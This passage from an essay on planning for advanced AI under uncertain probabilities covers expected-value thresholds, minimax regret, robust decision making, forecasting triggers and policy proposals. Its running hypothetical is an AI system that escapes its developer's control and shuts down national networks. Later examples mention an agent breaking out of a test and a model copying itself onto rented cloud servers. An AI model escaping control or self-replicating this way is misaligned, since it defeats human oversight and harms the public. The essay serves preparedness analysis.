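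Tarsney built a model of this fading in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to buy vitamin A supplements for children in poor countries, which saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. In simplified form, the expected value of reducing the risk is

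$$p\int_0^\infty v(t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

where $p$ is how much the money raises the probability of survival, $v(t)$ is the value of civilization in year $t$, and $r$ is the yearly chance that some later event cancels the difference.

Tarsney sets $p$ at 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He calculates that $1 million buys about two trillionths of all the work that people will do over the next thousand years, so setting $p$ at this value amounts to assuming that all that work together could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. He intends this to be cautious, and other estimates he mentions imply values up to millions of times higher.

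If civilization stayed on Earth and produced 10 billion years of healthy life every year, the integral would be 10<sup>10</sup>/$r$. Reducing the risk would then be better than the supplements only if $r$ were below about one in 50 million a year. Tarsney also considers a civilization that eventually spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and the integral of $t^3e^{-rt}$ is $6/r^4$, so halving $r$ makes the far future 16 times as valuable. Reducing the risk is then better if $r$ is below about 0.000135 a year, or one in 7,400.

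Nobody knows whether $r$ is that low. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity an even chance of surviving the present century, which comes to about 0.7% a year if the risk is constant, or fifty times the crucial value. But a planner who is uncertain about $r$ has to average the expected value over the possible values of $r$, and the low ones contribute most of that average. Suppose she thinks it 99% likely that Rees's figure will apply forever, and 1% likely that $r$ is a tenth of the crucial value. In the second case the expected value is roughly 10,000 times that of the supplements, and after multiplying by 1% it is still a hundred times as much.

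Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritizing the far future looks strong for people who simply maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical rewards. People who distrust such probabilities have good reason to distrust that case too.

The fading hardly affects nearer events. Even at Rees's rate, there is about a 90% chance that nothing cancels a difference within 15 years. Someone who wants to prepare for transformative AI by 2036, for the sake of people alive then, doesn't need to work out what will happen in other star systems.

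### Whether the case for preparing is Pascalian

Critics often call arguments for preparing for advanced AI Pascalian, meaning that they rely on enormous stakes to make up for a negligible chance. Whether this is true depends on the probability. The table shows how large a loss a fully effective $1 billion measure must prevent to pay for itself in expected value.

| Chance of the danger | Smallest loss that justifies the measure | Rough comparison |
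|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 billion | A severe hurricane |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | A deep recession in a large economy |
| 1 in a million | $1 quadrillion | Eight years of world output |
| 1 in a billion | $1 quintillion | Eight thousand years of world output |

None of the puzzles arises when the probability is one in ten. That chance is far above Buffon's threshold, the loss is nowhere near any plausible upper limit on value, and a mistake in the reasoning would have to be very likely to change the decision much. All of the puzzles arise at one in a billion, because the measure is then worthwhile only if we can value losses far beyond anything people have experienced, and the estimate is more likely to be wrong than the danger is to occur. Karnofsky's estimate of more than 10% by 2036 belongs at the top of the table. So does a sceptic's 1%, since the loss would have to be only $100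 billion for the measure to be worthwhile.

Whether a small probability justifies a precaution depends largely on how burdensome the precaution is. Buckling a seatbelt takes a few seconds, and people aren't considered fanatical for doing it to guard against a very small chance of dying on any one trip. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts this example but denies that it justifies any sacrifice, however large, for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit.

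A more serious version of the charge concerns how much difference one person can make. Even if the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, one donation may reduce it by less than a trillionth. Bostrom once estimated that a future civilization could support at least 10<sup>52</sup> lives. If that figure has a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 10<sup>−20</sup> would still save 10<sup>30</sup> lives in expectation, which hardly anything else could match. The philosopher Dylan Balfour turns this reasoning into a new mugging in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, where a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint because doing so has an infinitesimal chance of affecting the future of humanity.

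Defenders compare such donations to voting, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* does. In a large national election, one vote may have only a one in many millions chance of deciding the result, but people don't usually think voters are being tricked. Tarsney adds that both cases involve small shifts in middling probabilities, not tiny probabilities. One more vote very slightly improves the chances of a candidate who is 50% likely to win, and humanity's chance of survival is also somewhere in the middle. He shows that even people who put a limit on value or ignore the tails can give great weight to these small shifts, so neither rule reliably lets anyone avoid the conclusion.

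The comparison with voting shows that a tiny contribution can be worthwhile, but not that a particular donation contributes anything. A vote always counts for the candidate the voter chose, while a research grant may achieve nothing or even speed up the danger.

It also matters whether we judge each contribution alone or all of them together. Anyone who dismissed each vote because it has only a small chance of deciding the election would have to conclude that no vote matters, just as the inspector concluded that no valve does. In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't remove the case for reducing the risk of extinction. An online *Summary* of the paper mentions an estimate that spending $1 billion would lower that risk by at least 1 in 100,000. This is below Buffon's threshold, but at the same rate a $100 billion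 program would lower the risk by 1 in 1,000, which is well above it.

We can test that estimate without counting future generations. If $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it saves 82,000 of the 8.2 billion people now alive in expectation, at about $12,000 each. Vitamin supplements can save a life for about $3,000, but rich countries regularly spend millions of dollars on safety measures for each life they expect to save. If the estimate is right, a government could justify the money in the same way as other safety spending. But the estimate is a judgment that nobody has been able to check. If $1 billion lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 billion, it saves less than one living person in expectation. Supporters would then have to appeal to the vast number of people who might live later, and it would be fair to call their argument Pascalian.

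## How to plan when the probability is disputed

People can disagree about how likely a danger is and still agree on what to do about it. Suppose a government is worried about an AI system that escapes its developer's control and shuts down computer networks across the country, causing $100 billion of damage. For $1 billion, the government could train a response team that would prevent a fifth of the damage. The program is worthwhile if $p$, the chance of a shutdown, is high enough:

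$$p>\frac{C}{rL}=\frac{1}{0.2\times100}=5\%$$

Here $C$ is the cost of preparing, $L$ is the loss and $r$ is the share of the loss that preparing would prevent. An official who puts the chance at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 40% should both support the program, so they don't need to settle who is right. A sceptic who says 1% should oppose it.

The rule is less helpful when nobody knows $r$, which is common for a danger that has never occurred, because the threshold can then be almost anything.

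| Share of the damage prevented | Smallest chance that justifies the program |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |

If the team would prevent only 5% of the damage, the official who puts the probability at 10% should oppose the program and the one who puts it at 40% should support it. Finding out how much damage the team would prevent might then do more to settle the vote than another forecast.

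Officials who can't determine $r$ exactly can use its average. An even chance of preventing either none or 40% of the damage is as good, on average, as being certain to prevent 20%. The average has to include the ways a program could backfire. If there is a one-in-four chance that hackers steal the team's list of weak points and make the damage 20% worse, the average falls from 20% to 10% and the threshold doubles to 10%. The average should also cover only the futures in which the shutdown happens. If the shutdown would probably happen early, while the team is still in training, $r$ is lower still.

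A government can learn something about $r$ from exercises. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on a series of RAND exercises about a robot insurgency. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but it can't show how much damage a good plan would prevent.

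### Rules that leave out the probability

Some officials may refuse to give any probability. Suppose they can also choose a larger program, which costs $25 billion and prevents 60% of the damage. The table shows each program's cost plus the remaining damage, in billions of dollars.

| Choice | Total if the shutdown happens | Total if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 35 |
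| Small program | 81 | 1 | 16 |
| Large program | 65 | 25 | 25 |

One rule is to pick the choice whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is the large program. This amounts to planning as if the shutdown were certain. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing choices by their regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that happens. If the shutdown happens, the large program would have been best, so the small program's regret is 81 − 65 = 16. If it doesn't, doing nothing would have been best, and the small program's regret is 1. Under minimax regret, a planner picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest, which is the small program. Anyone who minimizes expected cost and puts the chance of a shutdown between 5% and 60% would also pick it.

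Minimax regret would give the same answer if everyone agreed that the chance was one in a million, so it makes sense only for futures that people take seriously. The answer can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes banning the most capable AI systems, which would prevent the shutdown completely but cost $40 billion in lost benefits. The largest regret becomes $41 billion for the small program, $25 billion for the large one and $40 billion for the ban. The large program is now the minimax regret choice, although the only change was adding the ban. Officials who minimize expected cost would still choose the small program, whether they put the chance of a shutdown at 10% or 40%.

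### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Both tables contain only two futures. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) propose using computers to examine hundreds to millions. In their method, robust decision making, the planner looks for a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values, rather than the best plan for the likeliest future.

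To apply it to the network shutdown, the officials would first list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control (such as when the shutdown comes and how quickly it spreads), the measures by which different people would judge the result, and the ways in which actions and uncertainties might combine to produce it. A computer then tries each plan under thousands of combinations of the uncertainties. Suppose the small program fails badly in 1,400 of 10,000 simulated futures, and in 1,100 of those failures the shutdown comes within three years, before the team is ready. The officials might then plan to hire experienced people for the first three years, and run the simulation again to see where the revised plan fails.

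The officials chose which futures to simulate, and a different choice would have given a different count, so the 1,400 failures don't mean that the plan has a 14% chance of failing.

Lempert and his colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed strategies they tested was robust, but strategies that change with conditions did better. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes one such strategy for climate policy, a "safety valve" that keeps emissions falling without letting the cost get too high.

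The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. They simulated 23,508 futures with different climates, water demands and operating rules. The river's lower states were vulnerable in futures where its average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The planners then tested strategies that add conservation or new supplies only when reservoir levels or recent flows drop below set limits.

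The river study had a detailed model of dams and water flows. Nobody has a comparable model of how advanced AI would affect a society, so a simulation would mostly work out the consequences of its makers' guesses. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, says that the purpose is to improve decisions, not predictions. This is a fair defense because guesses are often enough to expose a weak plan, though they can't reveal a weakness that appears only in a future nobody has thought of.

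### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Scenario planners use a handful of detailed stories instead of thousands of simulations. In one of the stories that planners at the oil company Shell wrote in the early 1970s, oil producers forced up the price, as they did in 1973. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) write in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that scenario planners believe people can judge only how plausible each possible future is, because there are so many. Forecasters believe they can calculate odds, but they do it for narrow questions that may have little to do with the decision.

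*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners write the scenarios, then forecasters answer clusters of short-range questions that would show which scenario is emerging. *A new science of prediction* (Axios, 2020) explains that the hope is to prepare for rare surprises while still being able to set priorities.

For the network shutdown, one question might be whether an AI agent will break out of a government test within a year. Suppose the officials choose three questions, and a "yes" to each is three times as likely if a shutdown is coming as if it isn't. If all three answers are "yes" and the questions are otherwise independent, the odds rise by a factor of 27. The official who started at 10% should now say 75%, and the one who started at 40% should say about 95%. Both should now support the large program. In practice,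 the odds should rise by much less if a single advance in AI produced all three answers, which might happen.

Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, turn the idea into a procedure for RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Planners agree on the topic, write scenarios and break them down into drivers and observable signals. They turn the signals into forecasting questions and keep the ones whose answers would be most useful for the decision. They revise the scenarios as the forecasts change, and brief policymakers in time for the next round of planning. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters should compare policies. An official told that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance.

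### Precautions have risks too

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a weak version of the precautionary principle, and it still allows weighing costs against benefits. A stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. In the network example, the stronger version would probably mean the ban.

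Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including precautions. The ban would prevent a shutdown by an escaped AI system, but it would also take away tools that protect networks from ordinary criminals. Nobody can show that either course is safe, so anyone who followed the principle strictly could neither impose the ban nor decline to impose it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice some risks and overlook others.

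He still accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments count the costs and risks of the precautions. His objection is strong against the ban but much weaker against the response team, which would do little harm if the shutdown never happened.

### When it pays to wait

Officials who disagree about a probability can also wait until they know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting can be worthwhile before an irreversible step, such as building a dam that floods a valley, because people can still build the dam later but can't get the valley back. With a possible disaster, though, failing to prepare may be the irreversible step.

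The table compares five plans for the network shutdown by their expected cost in billions of dollars. If the officials simply wait, they get a warning early enough to start the large program in 30% of the cases where a shutdown is coming. In the last plan, they start the small program now and expand it after a warning. The team also watches for signs of trouble, which raises the chance of a timely warning to 80%.

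| Plan | If the chance is 10% | If the chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 40 |
| Small program only | 9 | 33 |
| Large program now | 29 | 41 |
| Wait, then start the large program after a warning | 9 | 36 |
| Small program now, expanded after a warning | 8 | 28 |

Both officials should prefer the last plan. But if a timely warning were certain, plain waiting would be cheapest for both, at 6.5 and 26.

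A warning helps only if it comes while there is still time to prepare. If a team takes three years to train, two years' notice is too little, and with AI there may be no more than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even very capable AI might not speed this up much. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke starts coming under the kitchen door.

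They also accept that some work should wait. If AI will soon be far better at discovering drugs, for example, there is less reason to spend money searching for them by hand now.

### Triggers and if-then commitments

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that sets off a prepared response. People can agree on one without agreeing on when the event will happen, or whether it ever will. AI companies have adopted triggers as if-then commitments, which Karnofsky described in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, then it will prevent users from getting that help. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such commitments place little burden on a company whose models never reach the threshold, because it only has to make the promise and run the tests.

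A trigger has to leave time for the response. METR's time horizon for AI has recently been growing about eightfold a year, so if the response takes a year to carry out, a trigger based on that measure has to be set at about one-eighth of the dangerous level. At that point the danger will still look remote, and people may be reluctant to act.

They may also disagree about whether AI has reached the threshold. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues cite climate negotiations as a case where disagreement over thresholds blocked joint action. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), they add that AI companies' published thresholds differ widely, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep pace with rivals. The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in February 2026 makes any slowdown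 depend on what its competitors verifiably do.

Sarma and colleagues propose that governments reconsider their assumptions when AI reaches certain milestones, such as completing several-week software projects without help or largely automating more than half of AI research. They advise against tying these milestones to a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay hard for years, and no single result changed policy much. They are probably right that officials can't choose the best response years in advance. But a milestone that leads only to a review is easy to ignore, so it would help to set at least the date of the review and who has to act on it.

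### Counting false alarms

Triggers can go off when there is no danger, and the table of plans leaves out this possibility. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a false alarm sets off the expansion when no shutdown is coming, the expected cost of the last plan rises from about 8 to 10 for the official who says 10%, and the small program alone becomes a better choice for her. For the official who says 40%, the cost rises from 28 to 29, and the last plan is still the best.

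False alarms are normal even under a good rule for deciding when to prepare. If the chance of disaster is 5% each time and preparing is barely worthwhile at that chance, the government will, on average, prepare for 19 disasters that don't happen for each one that does.

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 shows how such a decision can be reasonable and still go badly. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. In a history written for the next administration, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reported that the experts' private estimates of the chance of an epidemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%, but that nobody had asked for numbers when the government made its decision.

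Those estimates were high enough to justify making the vaccine. The flu pandemic of 1968 killed about 100,000 Americans. If vaccination could have prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic, then even with a 2% chance of one, the program would have saved 1,000 lives on average, at a cost of $135,000 each. Nobody had foreseen the paralyzing illness, which affected a little over 400 people, most of whom recovered.

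The harder question was whether to vaccinate people before the virus had spread. Neustadt and Fineberg criticized the government for deciding to make the vaccine and deciding to use it at the same time, without setting a point at which to reconsider. Over the summer, the flu season in the southern hemisphere, no outbreak appeared anywhere. Each month without one made an epidemic less likely and strengthened the case for storing the vaccine. Officials feared that flu would spread faster than they could distribute the vaccine. This fear was reasonable, since vaccinating some 40 million people took eleven weeks, but they could have agreed in March to review the decision in August.

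False alarms can also make people less willing to respond to the next warning. Suppose the response team depends on companies disconnecting their networks when asked, and each false alarm reduces $r$ by a tenth of its current value. After seven false alarms, $r$ has fallen by more than half and the 5% threshold has risen to about 10%. This is a reason to make the first response to a trigger cheap and easy to reverse.

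### What planners propose for AI

Sarma and colleagues discuss a common argument that preparing too little for advanced AI would do more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the experts and testing facilities that a government paid for in the 2020s will still have been useful. They also give the case against overpreparing, which is that rules can favor large companies over startups and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the discoveries they prevent. They warn that people can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a catastrophe. The argument for preparing early is strong for testing facilities, which are cheap and have other uses, but much weaker for strict rules.

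They therefore separate measures that are useful no matter when AI arrives from those whose value depends on the date. The first group includes technical expertise in government, good tests of AI systems and international forums. The second includes strict safety rules in the near term, which make sense if AI is coming soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which makes sense if it isn't. They also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should guide it.

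| Policy | Evidence to act on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | What a model can do before its release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists |
| Research, computing and training | None; continue steadily | The work takes years, and stopping and starting is costly |
| Help for workers | Changes in jobs, wages and productivity | These effects are measurable, if they develop over years |

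Even for workers, the government would have to set up retraining and expand unemployment insurance in advance. Sarma and his colleagues admit that if AI arrives within a few years, much of the preparation they recommend won't be ready.

From 2008 to 2020, pandemic flu topped Britain's list of national risks, but Britain hadn't prepared for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as Covid-19 did. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend imagining many different crises and planning around the abilities that would help a government in most of them. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers, for example, who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would it have to shut the computers down?

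A pilot study compared government abilities across 28 scenarios covering loss of control, seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. It used several decision rules, including one that favored measures that help without backfiring and one that counted only the worst cases. Most rules ranked the abilities in nearly the same order, with mobilizing institutions and joint international action near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities decisive enough to stop a crisis. Mobilizing institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%. Coordination therefore seems useful in many scenarios but rarely enough to stop a crisis by itself.

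The researchers had time to rate only 13 of 65 abilities and did the ratings themselves, so they don't put much weight on the ranking. They also found that in some loss-of-control scenarios, a government needed 12 of the 13 abilities at once, and lacking any one of them could ruin the response. If that finding holds up, a program that paid for half of them might prevent almost none of the damage, and the simple rule would overstate its value.

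MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparing early. They think AI will more likely than not compress a hundred years of technological progress into a decade or less at some point this century. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. They want governments to hire more technical experts, make it easier for officials to use AI, and begin work on laws for outer space and for AI systems that may have feelings.

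Some agreements may be possible only while nobody knows who will lead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of a vastly richer world to a 20% chance of controlling all of it, but whoever wins will no longer have a reason to share. This is a good argument for negotiating early, though MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it would be very hard to make such promises credible.

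They say that we would lose little by doing much of this preparation, even if the transformation never comes. That is true of training officials but not of everything they suggest. They discuss slowing AI progress at its fastest point, and starting the acceleration sooner to spread it over more years. Starting sooner could be disastrous if the dangers emerge before the safeguards are ready.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" for resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. They recommend giving defenders good AI tools, requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening institutions such as the press. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because such limits are hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on the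 same few systems. If one of those systems failed or malicious people gained control of it, the damage would be greater.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, but for reasons of national security. They advise the United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

### Where the proposals agree

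These writers disagree by decades about when AI will transform society, but they all favor resilience or better-prepared governments. Most also want better information about what AI can do and officials who understand it. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together members of Congress and outside experts to discuss similar "no-regrets" steps. The name is slightly exaggerated, because a government that spends $1 billion on a response team it never needs has still lost that money.

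The biggest disagreement is over who should have access to powerful AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse would consider mandatory testing before release and want to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons, out of general circulation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions designed for superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Sarma and his colleagues would make strict rules depend on evidence that powerful AI is close. Governments can't postpone this choice indefinitely, because once a company has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back.

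The shared measures are easier to agree on because they are cheap, but they may not be enough. In the network example, everyone who puts the chance of a shutdown between 5% and 60% should choose the $1 billion program over the $25 billion one. Even with that program, the country still suffers $80 billion of damage if the shutdown happens.
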